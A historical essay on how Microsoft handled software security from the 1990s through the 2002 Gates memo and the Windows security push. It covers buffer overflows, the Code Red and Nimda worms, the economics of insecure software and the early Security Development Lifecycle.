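# Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative and the Security Development Lifecycle

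## Software flaws, patches and Microsoft's incentives before 2001

Microsoft began Trustworthy Computing, a company-wide program for security, privacy, reliability and business practices, in January 2002, when its chairman, Bill Gates, e-mailed every employee about it. Windows developers stopped their other work to look for security flaws. Over the next few years, the company also began releasing security updates on a set day each month and drew up the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of mandatory security tasks for each phase of building software. People still argue about how much safer these changes made software, and about whether the companies that now train the most capable AI models face similar pressure and have similar remedies. The story starts with how software makers, especially Microsoft, dealt with security in the 1990s.

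### Windows and its web server

An operating system is the software that controls a computer's processor time, memory and disks and lets other programs run. Microsoft's operating system, Windows, went on sale in 1985 as a graphical layer on top of an older product, MS-DOS, and took over more of the underlying work with each version. PC makers typically installed it before selling their machines. In its November 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95 percent in the last couple of years.

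Microsoft also sold Windows for servers, the machines that hold websites, mail and company data. Its web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), was the program that received a request from someone's browser and sent back the page. Microsoft was far from dominant in this market. In January 2001, IIS ran 21.4 percent of websites and Apache, a free rival, ran almost 59 percent, according to the monthly Netcraft survey as reproduced in ServerWatch's *The January 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey is out* (2001). In Netcraft's April count of active sites, IIS had 26 percent and Apache nearly 62 percent (Bekker, *Netcraft Numbers*, 2001). But IIS still ran 5.9 million sites in January, and Microsoft software ran 49 percent of the sites that handled encrypted transactions, including credit card payments.

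### What a flaw is and how an attacker uses it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. Most programming errors make a program misbehave without creating a vulnerability. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability, and a patch (or security update) is a change to released software that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability that attackers use before any patch exists is called a zero-day.

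The buffer overflow was the most notorious kind of vulnerability in this period. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1996 under the pseudonym Aleph One, gave the classic explanation, using a program of a few lines. The program sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a piece of text, at one byte per character. It then copies the text into the buffer with a standard C function that keeps copying until the text ends, without checking whether it fits. Directly after the buffer, the memory holds the saved frame pointer, a 4-byte bookkeeping value, and the 4-byte return address, which determines where the processor continues once the current function has finished. A long enough text overwrites both.

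| Bytes of the input | Where they land | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | The buffer | None; this is the intended use |
| 17–20 | The saved frame pointer | The program loses a bookkeeping value |
| 21–24 | The return address | The input now determines where the program continues |
| 25 onward | The function's argument and the memory beyond it | The program loses more data |

Aleph One's input consisted of 255 letters "A". A computer stores that letter as the hexadecimal number 41, so the return address became 41414141. The program had no memory at that address, so it crashed. An attacker can exploit the same error with input that contains machine instructions and, in bytes 21 to 24, the address of those instructions. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to that address and runs the attacker's code with all the program's rights.

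The flaw is trivial to fix with a copy function that stops after 16 bytes. Finding the code that needs the fix is harder, because Windows 2000 had some 35 million lines of code and Microsoft's programmers wrote mostly in C and its successor C++, neither of which checks such lengths automatically.

How much harm an overflow does depends on who can reach the faulty code and what rights the program has. A system's attack surface consists of the parts that an outsider can reach and try to misuse. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, and his colleagues Pincus and Wing later proposed a way to measure it in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, which compares versions of a system by their opportunities for attack instead of by their known bugs.

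By that standard Windows 2000 did badly. Critics complained of its "everything on" installation, according to OODA Loop's *Windows Server 2003* (2003). Setup installed IIS by default with all its secondary services, including internet printing, which hardly anyone needed, and sample files that anonymous visitors could open. Microsoft turned features on by default because customers wanted them and could then use them without instructions or a call to the help line. Steve Lipner, who came to Microsoft to run its security response team, told David Stevenson of *CODE Magazine* in 2002 that features had run whether or not the customer needed them, some with "local system" privilege, which gives a program almost complete control of the machine. The defaults also left customers with more machines to patch when a flaw was found. In *Attack Surface* (2004) Howard asked developers to consider whether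 a flaw would force a customer to patch the 4 machines that used a feature or the 400 that had received it by default.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Outsiders found many of the flaws in Microsoft's products, and in the mid-1990s they reported them through personal contacts. From March 1996, David LeBlanc worked at Internet Security Systems, a small firm that made a tool for detecting network weaknesses. In *Before We Had MSRC* (2009), a post on Microsoft's developer blogs, LeBlanc described a phone call from Jim Kelly, who worked on the security of Windows NT (the business version of Windows) and asked to hear about problems first. LeBlanc sent him whatever flaws turned up. Some fixes took a week or two and others longer, and one weakness in the handling of network connections took three or four attempts to fix. Once a fix existed, LeBlanc added a check for the flaw to his firm's product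 and then discussed the flaw in public. By his account, Microsoft fixed everything he reported in three years, and he never had to threaten to publish.

Other researchers did publish, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list for detailed discussion of vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Microsoft disliked this. In the fall of 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of its response team, wrote an article attacking the publication of step-by-step exploits as "information anarchy". Some researchers dismissed the article as self-serving, according to Fisher (2002) in *Microsoft Security Guru Leaves Post*.

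Microsoft released each patch whenever it was ready, with a notice called a security bulletin. Customers had to learn of the patch, decide whether they needed it, and install it on every affected machine. Many did so late or never. The best evidence from the time concerns other vendors' software. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied records from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for reports of break-ins. One case involved phf, a small directory program that came with two free web servers. Jennifer Myers disclosed a flaw in it on February 5, 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. In June someone released a script that automated the attack. Break-ins didn't rise sharply until August, six months after the fix, and they continued until November 1998.

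They picked the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents, and the data include only victims who chose to report, so these cases are worse than typical ones. Even so, disclosure alone brought few intrusions, which surged once ready-made tools let unskilled people carry them out. That supports Culp's complaint about published exploit code more than it supports any objection to disclosure itself. A patch also protected customers only once they installed it, and cautious organizations had good reason to delay, since they needed to test whether the patch would break something else.

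*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the University of Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, illustrates a deeper problem with finding flaws one at a time. It supposes that a product like Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester finds any particular one about once in a billion hours. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours, roughly the working year of 5,000 people, will find about 10,000. That is only one percent of the total, so there is about a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and ten percent, which is an arithmetic error; the corrected figures strengthen its argument.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort, which is still far less than the defender's.

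Anderson's model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, but some are easier than others, and LeBlanc remembered a lot of "low hanging fruit". A defender who removes the obvious flaws therefore gains more than the model predicts. Anderson himself saw two better ways to help the defender. A single measure, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program), might remove a whole class of flaws at once. Or the designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though he doubted that a company in Microsoft's position would do it.

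### Microsoft's two security teams

By the late 1990s the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) had replaced the informal contacts. Culp had spent five years there by December 2002, which puts its beginnings in 1997 or 1998. In January 2000 Microsoft relaunched it as the one group in the company responsible for vulnerabilities in all products, and promised to respond to every report within 24 hours (Microsoft, 2000). The center worked with the product teams on a fix and then told customers about it. In the same announcement Culp described Windows 2000 as the most secure operating system the company had ever shipped.

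The center had little power over the people who wrote the code. Christopher Budd joined it in April 2001, when it belonged to the marketing organization for Windows Server. In *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*, an article for BetaNews, Budd recalled that product groups sometimes resisted fixing flaws so strongly that the staff kept a list of their usual excuses. These included that nobody would find the flaw because nobody had so far, and that the problem was only theoretical. LeBlanc, however, remembered a company that fixed everything. Both men made careers at Microsoft, which gave them reason to think well of it, and both wrote many years afterwards. Perhaps their accounts differ because they dealt with different people. Kelly was the architect of the Windows NT security subsystem and could get his own code changed, whereas Budd's team had to persuade groups all over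 the company whose schedules had no room for fixes.

The second team, the Secure Windows Initiative, tried to prevent flaws instead of repairing them. Lipner dated its start to early 2000, about the time Windows 2000 shipped. Despite its name, it served the whole company. Its job was to rid ordinary code of vulnerabilities, while others handled security features such as encryption. In *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, Howard described its members as consultants. They held "Security Review Days", on which a product team spent the morning learning about buffer overflows and similar errors and then searched its own code for them. For harder problems, they read code line by line, perhaps ten pages at a time. They also answered more than 50 e-mails a day from developers. After each security bulletin, they traced the origin of the flaw and added the lesson to their training. Microsoft Research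 built the patterns they found into tools that scanned code automatically.

This work was sensible, and later programs kept much of it, but it was small relative to the task. The initiative trained more than 3,000 people in one year, but few developers had any earlier training in writing secure code, and product teams had no general obligation to follow its advice. In 2022, Howard wrote on Microsoft's security blog that the approach had worked well but "simply wasn't scalable".

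### Why weak security paid

Microsoft was rich enough to hire more security engineers, and Anderson's paper argues that incentives explain why it had not. His first example was cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they bore the losses and spent the money more effectively. Anderson argued that problems arise when one party can protect a system but another suffers when it fails.

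An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. According to the antitrust court, Windows benefited from this because users want the system with the most applications, and developers write first for the system with the most users. By 1999 Windows had more than 70,000 applications, against some 12,000 for Apple's Mac. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but reached only about 2,500 applications and gave up in 1996. The early leader in such a market tends to win nearly all of it, so a company that delays a release for security may lose the market to one that doesn't. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational.

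The race also affected what Microsoft shipped, because a vendor must please application developers to win, and strict security gets in their way. Windows 95 and 98 had almost no access controls. Windows NT had them, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

Microsoft had 95 percent of the market and could have spent some of its profits on quality, but it lost few sales because of poor security since, as the court found, its customers had nowhere else to go. It did have to sell new versions to people who already owned an old one, and for that it needed visible new features.

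Even buyers who wanted better security could not easily reward it. Anderson borrowed an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. If a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price drops to $1,000. Software buyers were in the same position because they could see features but not missing length checks. Official certification under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, was little help because the vendor chose and paid the evaluator and could shop around for a lenient one.

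Much of the harm fell on third parties. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer owner might pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but probably not even $1 to stop it from being used to attack others. Vendors earned nothing by supplying protection that owners would not pay for.

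Anderson gave a theory with well-chosen examples, but he did not measure what Microsoft spent on security or what more spending would have achieved. The theory fits LeBlanc's view that Microsoft was about as good, or as bad, at writing secure code as the rest of the industry, which is what one would expect if the fault lay more in the market than in one careless company. It also implies that Microsoft would change only when it began losing customers over insecurity. This was unlikely on the desktop but plausible in web servers, because Apache was free and already ran most of the world's sites.

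## 2001: Code Red, Nimda and the loss of confidence in Windows

IIS came under this kind of pressure in the second half of 2001, after two worms spread through it. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help.

### Code Red

On June 18, 2001, Microsoft released a patch for a buffer overflow that the security firm eEye had found in IIS. The flaw was in idq.dll, a component that handled visitors' requests to the Windows indexing service. The component ran with operating system privileges, so anyone who overflowed its buffer could control the whole server. According to Microsoft's *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), the overflow happened before the component checked who was making the request, and attackers could exploit it even on servers where indexing was off. The component came with IIS, which was part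 of every default installation of Windows 2000 Server. Administrators could disconnect it, but Windows might reconnect it the next time they added or removed a feature.

On July 12 someone released a worm that exploited the flaw. Two eEye employees took it apart overnight and named it Code Red, after the variety of Mountain Dew they were drinking. It worked as follows:

1. An infected server chose IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) at random and tried to contact a web server at each one.
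2. If a server answered, the worm sent it a malformed request that contained a copy of the worm. On an unpatched IIS server, the request overflowed the buffer and the copy began to run.
3. The new copy started 100 parallel tasks. Ninety-nine searched for more victims, and the last one sometimes replaced the server's web pages with the message "Hacked by Chinese".
4. On the 20th of the month, all copies stopped spreading and began to flood the White House website with traffic. About a week later they went dormant.

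The first version spread slowly because of a programming error. Its random number generator, which chose the addresses to attack, used the same starting values on every machine. All copies therefore tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines they had already infected or could not infect. A version without the error appeared on the morning of July 19.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy measured the worm's spread. They monitored a block containing one 256th of all internet addresses, along with two smaller networks, and counted each machine that tried at least twice to reach a nonexistent web server. They found 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight, Greenwich time, as programmed. The White House reportedly moved its site to a new address, which avoided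 the flood of traffic because the worm targeted a fixed address.

Many of the victims were homes and small businesses, but the networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies don't switch off their public web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

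### How fast the worm grew

Within hours of the outbreak, Stuart Staniford of the security firm Silicon Defense posted a mathematical model of it, which he called "late night, hasty math" in Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*. The model held up well, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, gave the full version. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* the time in hours. At the start, each infected machine finds and infects *K* others per hour. Later, a share *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1 − *a*). The infected share therefore grows at the rate

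da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. The curve rises exponentially at first and flattens as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines to infect.

The best fit to the July 19 data was K = 1.8 per hour, which means the number of infected machines doubled every ln 2 / 1.8 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes, in the early phase. Starting from one infected machine in 359,000, the formula gives about 7.1 hours until half are infected. This is close to the real outbreak, which began at about 10:00 Greenwich time and had a fitted halfway point just before 17:00. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes only two and a half hours, so administrators had little time to react once they noticed the worm.

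The model assumes that every infected machine searches equally fast and that nobody installs a patch during the outbreak. It is less reliable for estimating the number of vulnerable machines. When Code Red became active again on August 1, the fitted rate was only 0.7 per hour, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40 percent of its July level. That estimate was probably too low. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected machines that day, 77 percent of the July figure. They had been testing 10,000 of the original victims each day, and only 32 percent had the patch before the worm returned.

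The share with the patch then rose to 64 percent, so a second outbreak led to more patching than two weeks of news coverage had. By August 14, 60 percent of victims in the United States had the patch, compared with 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China.

On August 4 an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began exploiting the same flaw. It sent seven-eighths of its probes to addresses similar to that of the infected machine, so it spread quickly inside any company it entered. It also left a back door that let anyone control the server.

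### Nimda

Nimda appeared on September 18, a week after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. It spread through e-mail, web servers and several other routes. Many observers at first took it for two separate outbreaks, an e-mail virus and a web server worm, according to eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*.

| Route | How Nimda used it |
|---|---|
| E-mail | It mailed itself to addresses it found on the victim's machine. With older versions of Internet Explorer installed, merely previewing the message ran the attachment. |
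| Web pages | It added code to the pages on infected servers, so that visitors downloaded the worm. Some browsers ran it automatically. |
| Shared folders | It copied itself into every network folder that the user could write to. |
| Flaws in IIS | It searched for servers with flaws that let outsiders run commands. |
| Back doors | It entered through those that Code Red II and another worm had left behind. |

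Patching every web server closed only one of these routes. Firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside, were little help because they let e-mail through. Mail filters looked for known attachments, so they missed Nimda during its first minutes or hours. Once an employee opened the message, the worm could attack the company's other machines from inside. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Staniford and colleagues saw connection attempts rise from almost none to nearly 100 per second in half an hour.

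Nimda was also harder to remove. Restarting a machine cleared Code Red from memory, but Nimda altered programs on the disk and emailed itself out again every ten days. According to CERT/CC (2001), the only safe way to remove it was to erase the disk and reinstall everything.

Well-run organizations could still keep Nimda out. Fernando Burbano, the State Department's chief information officer, was responsible for systems with 50,000 users in 169 countries. He reported 8 million Nimda attacks on the third day and said his staff had repelled the worm, as they had Code Red. Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001) quoted him crediting a list of common vulnerabilities from the FBI and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. His staff had patched most of the vulnerabilities on the list.

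### What the worms cost

Even the counts of infected machines, which come from direct measurement, need careful interpretation. Between August 2 and 16, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red at two million different IP addresses, but at no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers give a customer a new address at each connection, so one machine could appear under many addresses.

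The dollar figures are much less reliable, though the worms were certainly expensive. The most common estimate for Code Red and its successors, $2.6 billion, came from the research firm Computer Economics. That is about $7,200 for each machine in the July 19 count, which seems far too high when many of those machines were home or office PCs and the remedy was a restart and a free patch. Some companies did lose far more than that through downtime and staff hours, but nobody added up such losses from actual accounts. In March 2002, *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) put the combined cost of Code Red and Nimda at $5 billion without giving a source.

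### Pressure from customers, insurers and government

Gartner, a consulting firm that many large companies rely on when they buy technology, seldom warned clients off a particular product. In September 2001 its analyst John Pescatore advised businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", including Apache. Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*, reported his view that IIS was more expensive to own than its rivals because it needed patches almost weekly and installing them took work. Pescatore compared it to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you are prepared for a lot of repairs. He expected the attacks to continue until Microsoft had completely rewritten IIS, which he did not expect before the end of 2002.

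ZDNet's *Microsoft IIS miscast as network villain* disagreed with Gartner's advice, arguing that moving to another server would be extremely costly and would do little about the underlying problems. The slow patching after Code Red gives the second point some support, since a badly run Apache server would also have gone unpatched. Gartner's advice still mattered to Microsoft because it could cost the company sales.

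Insurers played a smaller role than the headlines suggested. J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, a Michigan firm that sold insurance against hacking, began charging Windows NT users 5 to 15 percent more in the spring of 2001, before either worm, and extended the surcharge to IIS that summer. After about 400 security assessments, the firm had concluded that administrators of Windows systems had less training and changed jobs more often, so patches went uninstalled. But Wurzler had eight employees, and the much larger AIG and Aon declined to follow, according to eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001). A typical policy cost about $4,000 a year per million dollars of cover, so the surcharge came to $600 at most. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh told eWeek that the industry had no statistics yet to justify different rates (*Insurer*, 2001). Insurers also worried that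 a single worm could hit all their clients at once.

Government buyers had more influence. In October John Gilligan, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, called on agencies to demand safer software and to pay extra for it. Jackson (2001) wrote in *CYBER EYE* that only security specialists had taken this idea seriously until then. Jackson also pointed out a practical obstacle, which was that buyers had no accepted standard for judging whether a product was safe. This was the same as Anderson's used-car problem, but a buyer as large as the Air Force could deal with the vendor directly. Gilligan became chief information officer in November, with control of $6 billion a year in technology spending, and met senior Microsoft executives. In March 2002, after Gates had sent his memo, Gilligan said publicly that the Air Force would take its business to whoever offered better security.

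### Microsoft's first answer

On October 3, two weeks after Nimda, Microsoft announced the Strategic Technology Protection Program. Brian Valentine, the head of the Windows division, admitted in an interview published by Microsoft (2001) that the company's system of notices and patches was "too time consuming and too hard" for customers. The first part, "Get Secure", offered a free telephone line for help with viruses, visits from account managers, and a kit of existing patches with a tool that switched off unneeded parts of IIS. The second part, "Stay Secure", promised combined patches for Windows 2000 every two months, automatic installation, and a way for companies to choose which updates their machines received.

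Michael Cherry, an independent analyst of Microsoft, saw a real change of attitude. He wrote in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) that the company had previously seemed to regard itself as merely a larger target, with no greater duty than its competitors. But one customer quoted in *Aiming at Security* (Fisher, 2001) said the program was "too little, too late" and contained nothing really new. Valentine conceded that Microsoft had released some of it before. The most useful new tools, for automatic and company-wide patching, were at least six months away.

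A more basic weakness was that most of the program helped customers repair software they had already bought, and only a few measures affected how Microsoft wrote it. The company would extend the Secure Windows Initiative to the next update of Windows 2000, examine that system's sensitive code with a new analysis tool, and ship the next version of IIS locked down by default, after an effort to remove its buffer overflows. Locking down IIS by default dealt directly with the cause of Code Red's reach. But product teams were still not generally required to put security ahead of features or release dates.

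### The flaw in Windows XP

Windows XP went on sale on October 25, 2001. Microsoft promoted it as its most secure system, and senior executive Jim Allchin called it dramatically more secure than any earlier version. Eight weeks later, on December 20, eEye and Microsoft disclosed a buffer overflow in XP's Universal Plug and Play service, which let a computer find and use other devices on a network with little or no setup. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. The service was on by default, and Maiffret (2001) warned in *Multiple Remote Windows XP/ME/98 Vulnerabilities* that every standard installation of XP was therefore vulnerable. In *Unchecked Buffer in Universal Plug and Play can Lead to System Compromise* (2001), Microsoft urged all XP customers to install its patch immediately.

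Gartner called the flaw "plug-and-prey" and took it as evidence that the Secure Windows Initiative had covered only server systems. But Fisher had reported in October that Microsoft used the initiative throughout the writing and debugging of XP. The reviewers may instead have missed old code. The privacy researcher Richard Smith told Internet News (*Privacy Expert Roots Out True Origin of "XP Flaw"*) that the bug came from Windows ME, an earlier home version, and was carried over into XP.

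Some of the coverage was unfair. ITPro Today's *Windows XP Warning Overblown* rejected an Associated Press report that Microsoft had known of the flaw for five weeks and done nothing, and noted that XP's automatic updates had delivered the fix to millions of people. That was a clear improvement on the summer, when most of Code Red's victims still lacked a patch that had been out for six weeks. But the flaw was another unchecked buffer in a service that ran by default, this time in a new product that Microsoft had promoted as secure. Gates sent his memo less than four weeks later.

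## 2002: the Gates memo and the halt of Windows development

### The memo

Gates e-mailed the memo to all full-time employees on January 15, 2002. It leaked the next day, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole text. Gates wrote to the staff about the company's highest priority every few years, and earlier memos had covered the internet and .NET, Microsoft's new platform for programs and services that exchange data online.

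In the memo's best-known passage, Gates wrote that Microsoft had attracted customers by adding features, but that when a team had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". If a feature might compromise someone's privacy, the team had to solve that problem first. These rules covered every kind of software at every stage of development. Gates set no budget or deadline and named no one to settle disputes between teams that wanted to ship and security reviewers who wanted a fix. The Associated Press reported that raises and bonuses for product engineers would depend partly on how secure their products were.

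Gates wanted computing to be "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". People in developed countries did not worry about whether the water would run, and they discussed confidential business by telephone, but some computer users would not install a new program for fear of making the machine unstable. The comparison works better for reliability than for security. A power company mostly has to cope with weather and wear, while a software company also faces people who look for its mistakes. Power and telephone companies also worked under close public regulation, which Gates did not mention.

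Gates was frank in the memo about the commercial motive. He wrote that making .NET trustworthy mattered more than any other part of Microsoft's work, because otherwise people would not be willing or able to use the rest. He also argued that only the redesign around .NET made trustworthy computing possible, so the memo was partly an argument for a product. Microsoft released the final code of the .NET Framework, the platform's core, that week.

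### How it came about

The work behind the memo began in the fall of 2001. In October the .NET security team asked Howard to look at some flaws it had found. Because of these flaws, the team paused development, trained everybody and searched for more flaws. Howard described this ".NET Security Stand Down" on Microsoft's security blog. Lipner told Stevenson that it ran through November and December, and that between one and two thousand people did nothing but security work until they were comfortable shipping the product.

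Meanwhile Craig Mundie, a chief technology officer who reported to Gates, was developing a broader program. In eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002), he recalled announcing at a November conference that Microsoft was going to change and that the rest of the industry would have to change too. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, his new book with LeBlanc. The following Monday Gates e-mailed to say he had read it and loved it. A few days later Mundie presented the program's four "pillars", from security to business practices, and Gates was convinced.

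Howard told this story twenty years later, and it may give his meeting too much weight, since Gates wrote in the memo that he had been working with Mundie's group for months. Lipner's colleagues planned and scheduled the halt of Windows development in December, and senior managers approved it before Gates wrote to the staff, so the memo did not start the halt. But Lipner said that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the wider initiative. Budd, who had dealt with reluctant product groups while working at the response center, wrote in BetaNews that the memo gave people like him leverage that their counterparts at other companies still lacked ten years later.

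### Doubts and tests

The memo announced Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company and was the first to cover all product groups. The Register criticized Gates for citing changes to the Outlook e-mail program as a good example of choosing security, saying Microsoft had made this simple fix only after years of public humiliation. If that was his idea of a job well done, it wrote, the memo was "another PR smokescreen". *Microsofts About-Face* (Fisher, 2002) reports that in the same week, customers could not download an important Internet Explorer patch for five days because of a fault in the system that directs computers to the right server.

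System administrators were more hopeful on the whole. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quoted several who remembered Gates's 1995 memo on the internet, after which Microsoft had changed direction. Another pointed out that Microsoft had promised a secure system with every recent version of Windows. In Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing’s Impact a Decade On* (2012), a former analyst recalled that Gartner had at first thought the initiative a great idea if Microsoft actually did it, but expected it to take years to show up in products.

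Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime critic of Microsoft, congratulated Gates at first. A month later, he wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that he could not tell whether the memo was a real change or marketing (Schneier, 2002). He recalled that Allchin had said in November that Windows XP contained no more buffer overflows, a few weeks before eEye disclosed one. Schneier thought a serious commitment would mean putting .NET on hold, probably for years, which Microsoft did not do.

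In *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), Schneier and Adam Shostack, another security specialist, had already proposed judging the company's sincerity by seven groups of changes that outsiders could check. Microsoft later made some of these changes.

| Test | Main demands | Later met? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data from code | No scripts in e-mail; macros (small programs) stored apart from Office documents | Partly. Outlook blocked dangerous attachments, but Office documents can still contain macros. |
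| Minimal defaults | Install as few features as possible | Largely, on servers. Microsoft turned off or reduced more than 30 settings in Windows Server 2003. |
| Separate services | Let customers install each function on its own | Partly. A setup tool let administrators choose which services a server ran. |
| Resilient software | Run server programs with fewer rights; drop automatic updates until they are safe | Partly. Many services lost their high privileges, but Microsoft expanded automatic updates. |
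| Transparency | Better logs and configuration tools; replace the Registry, Windows's obscure database of settings | Partly. Microsoft released a tool that found unsafe settings, but kept the Registry. |
| Early publication | Publish protocols a year before using them; consider opening the source code to inspection | No. Microsoft adopted no such waiting period and kept the Windows source code closed to the public. |
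| Work with outsiders | Reward independent researchers; set up an independent body to assess their findings | Partly, and late. Microsoft invited researchers to its BlueHat conference from 2005 and paid them over $40 million in the decade after 2011, but still assessed reports itself. |

Microsoft did best on the demands it could meet without breaking software that customers already used. Switching off a web server that the owner did not need was easy, but removing macros from Office documents would have disabled files that companies relied on. Schneier and Shostack's demand to suspend automatic updates now looks like a mistake. They worried about real risks, faulty patches and attackers hijacking the update mechanism, but the slow patching after Code Red had shown that leaving customers to install patches themselves was worse.

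The list set no target for reducing flaws or successful attacks, so despite its title, it measured effort more than results. Mundie did not want such targets, and told eWeek in March that Microsoft would not "move the needle" by measuring bug counts or vulnerability reports.

### The Windows security push

Microsoft called the halt a security push, a period in which a product team stops other work to find and fix security flaws. Glenn Pittaway, a Microsoft security director, recalled in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* that applying the .NET approach to Windows seemed ridiculous at first because Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker".

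In January the organizers wrote training material and checklists and built a database in which a named developer had to sign off on every file in Windows. In the last week of the month, about four people, including Howard, trained 8,500 employees in ten sessions in a room that held 950. Program managers, developers and testers took separate courses. On February 1 they all stopped their other work.

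The teams began with threat modeling, a structured search of a design for ways to attack it. They then set priorities based on how exposed each component was and how much damage its failure could do. According to *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002), program managers then reviewed their feature specifications, developers reviewed their code, and testers reviewed their test plans and scripts. Testers also attacked the product. A design review covered which features could be switched off or run with fewer rights, and where a second barrier could stop an attacker who got past the first.

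Sample code received the highest priority, although it did not run as part of Windows. Outside developers copied it into their own applications with as few changes as possible, so a flaw in an example could spread to many products that Microsoft could not patch.

The push needed the whole division because Windows had far too much code for the few consultants of the Secure Windows Initiative to cover. Divided among 8,500 people, the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 come to roughly 4,100 each, or about 100 per working day over two months. Each developer's real load was heavier, because many of the 8,500 were managers or testers, but still feasible.

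It is unclear how many flaws the push found. Lipner spoke only of "a batch" of vulnerabilities and another of design changes. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) described two months of analyzing design, code and documentation, and presented the results as a new process and lessons for later projects. Without a count, outsiders could not compare the findings with the vulnerabilities that surfaced later.

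The design changes are easier to check. Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft called Windows .NET Server during development, left IIS off unless an administrator chose to install it. Some of the changes also went into Service Pack 1 for Windows XP, a free collection of updates. Lipner gave several examples:

- Services that had run with almost complete control of the machine now often ran under accounts with few rights, so an attacker who took one over could do less.
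- Windows programs load shared code from files called DLLs. Windows used to look for them in the folder where the user was working before it looked in its own system folder, so an attacker could plant a malicious file there under the name of a real one. The new version searched the system folder first.
- Other people on the network could by default only read a newly shared folder, not change its contents. Lipner discovered this when he tried to copy his own data and got an "Access Denied" message.

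After the push, Microsoft also compiled the server system with the /GS compiler option, which places a check value between a function's buffers and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the check value, and the program stops with an error before it can jump to the attacker's code. An attacker can still crash the program, but taking control of it becomes much harder. Anderson had recommended this kind of measure, and it covered even flaws that no reviewer had found.

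Not every customer welcomed the new defaults. One company's chief information officer asked Microsoft for a tool that would turn everything back on automatically.

Microsoft had planned to halt development for 30 days. Gates told customers in July that the halt had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. That is about $12,000 per engineer, or roughly two months' salary. Other figures are higher. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks, and at the launch of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, spoke of a $200 million investment, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003). These higher figures may include the fixes, which continued after most people had returned to normal work.

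The push also delayed the server system, which Microsoft postponed in March 2002, according to an eWeek timeline, and released in April 2003. In September 2002, Lipner still expected it by the end of the year. His forecast already allowed for the push, so the last few months of delay probably had other causes.

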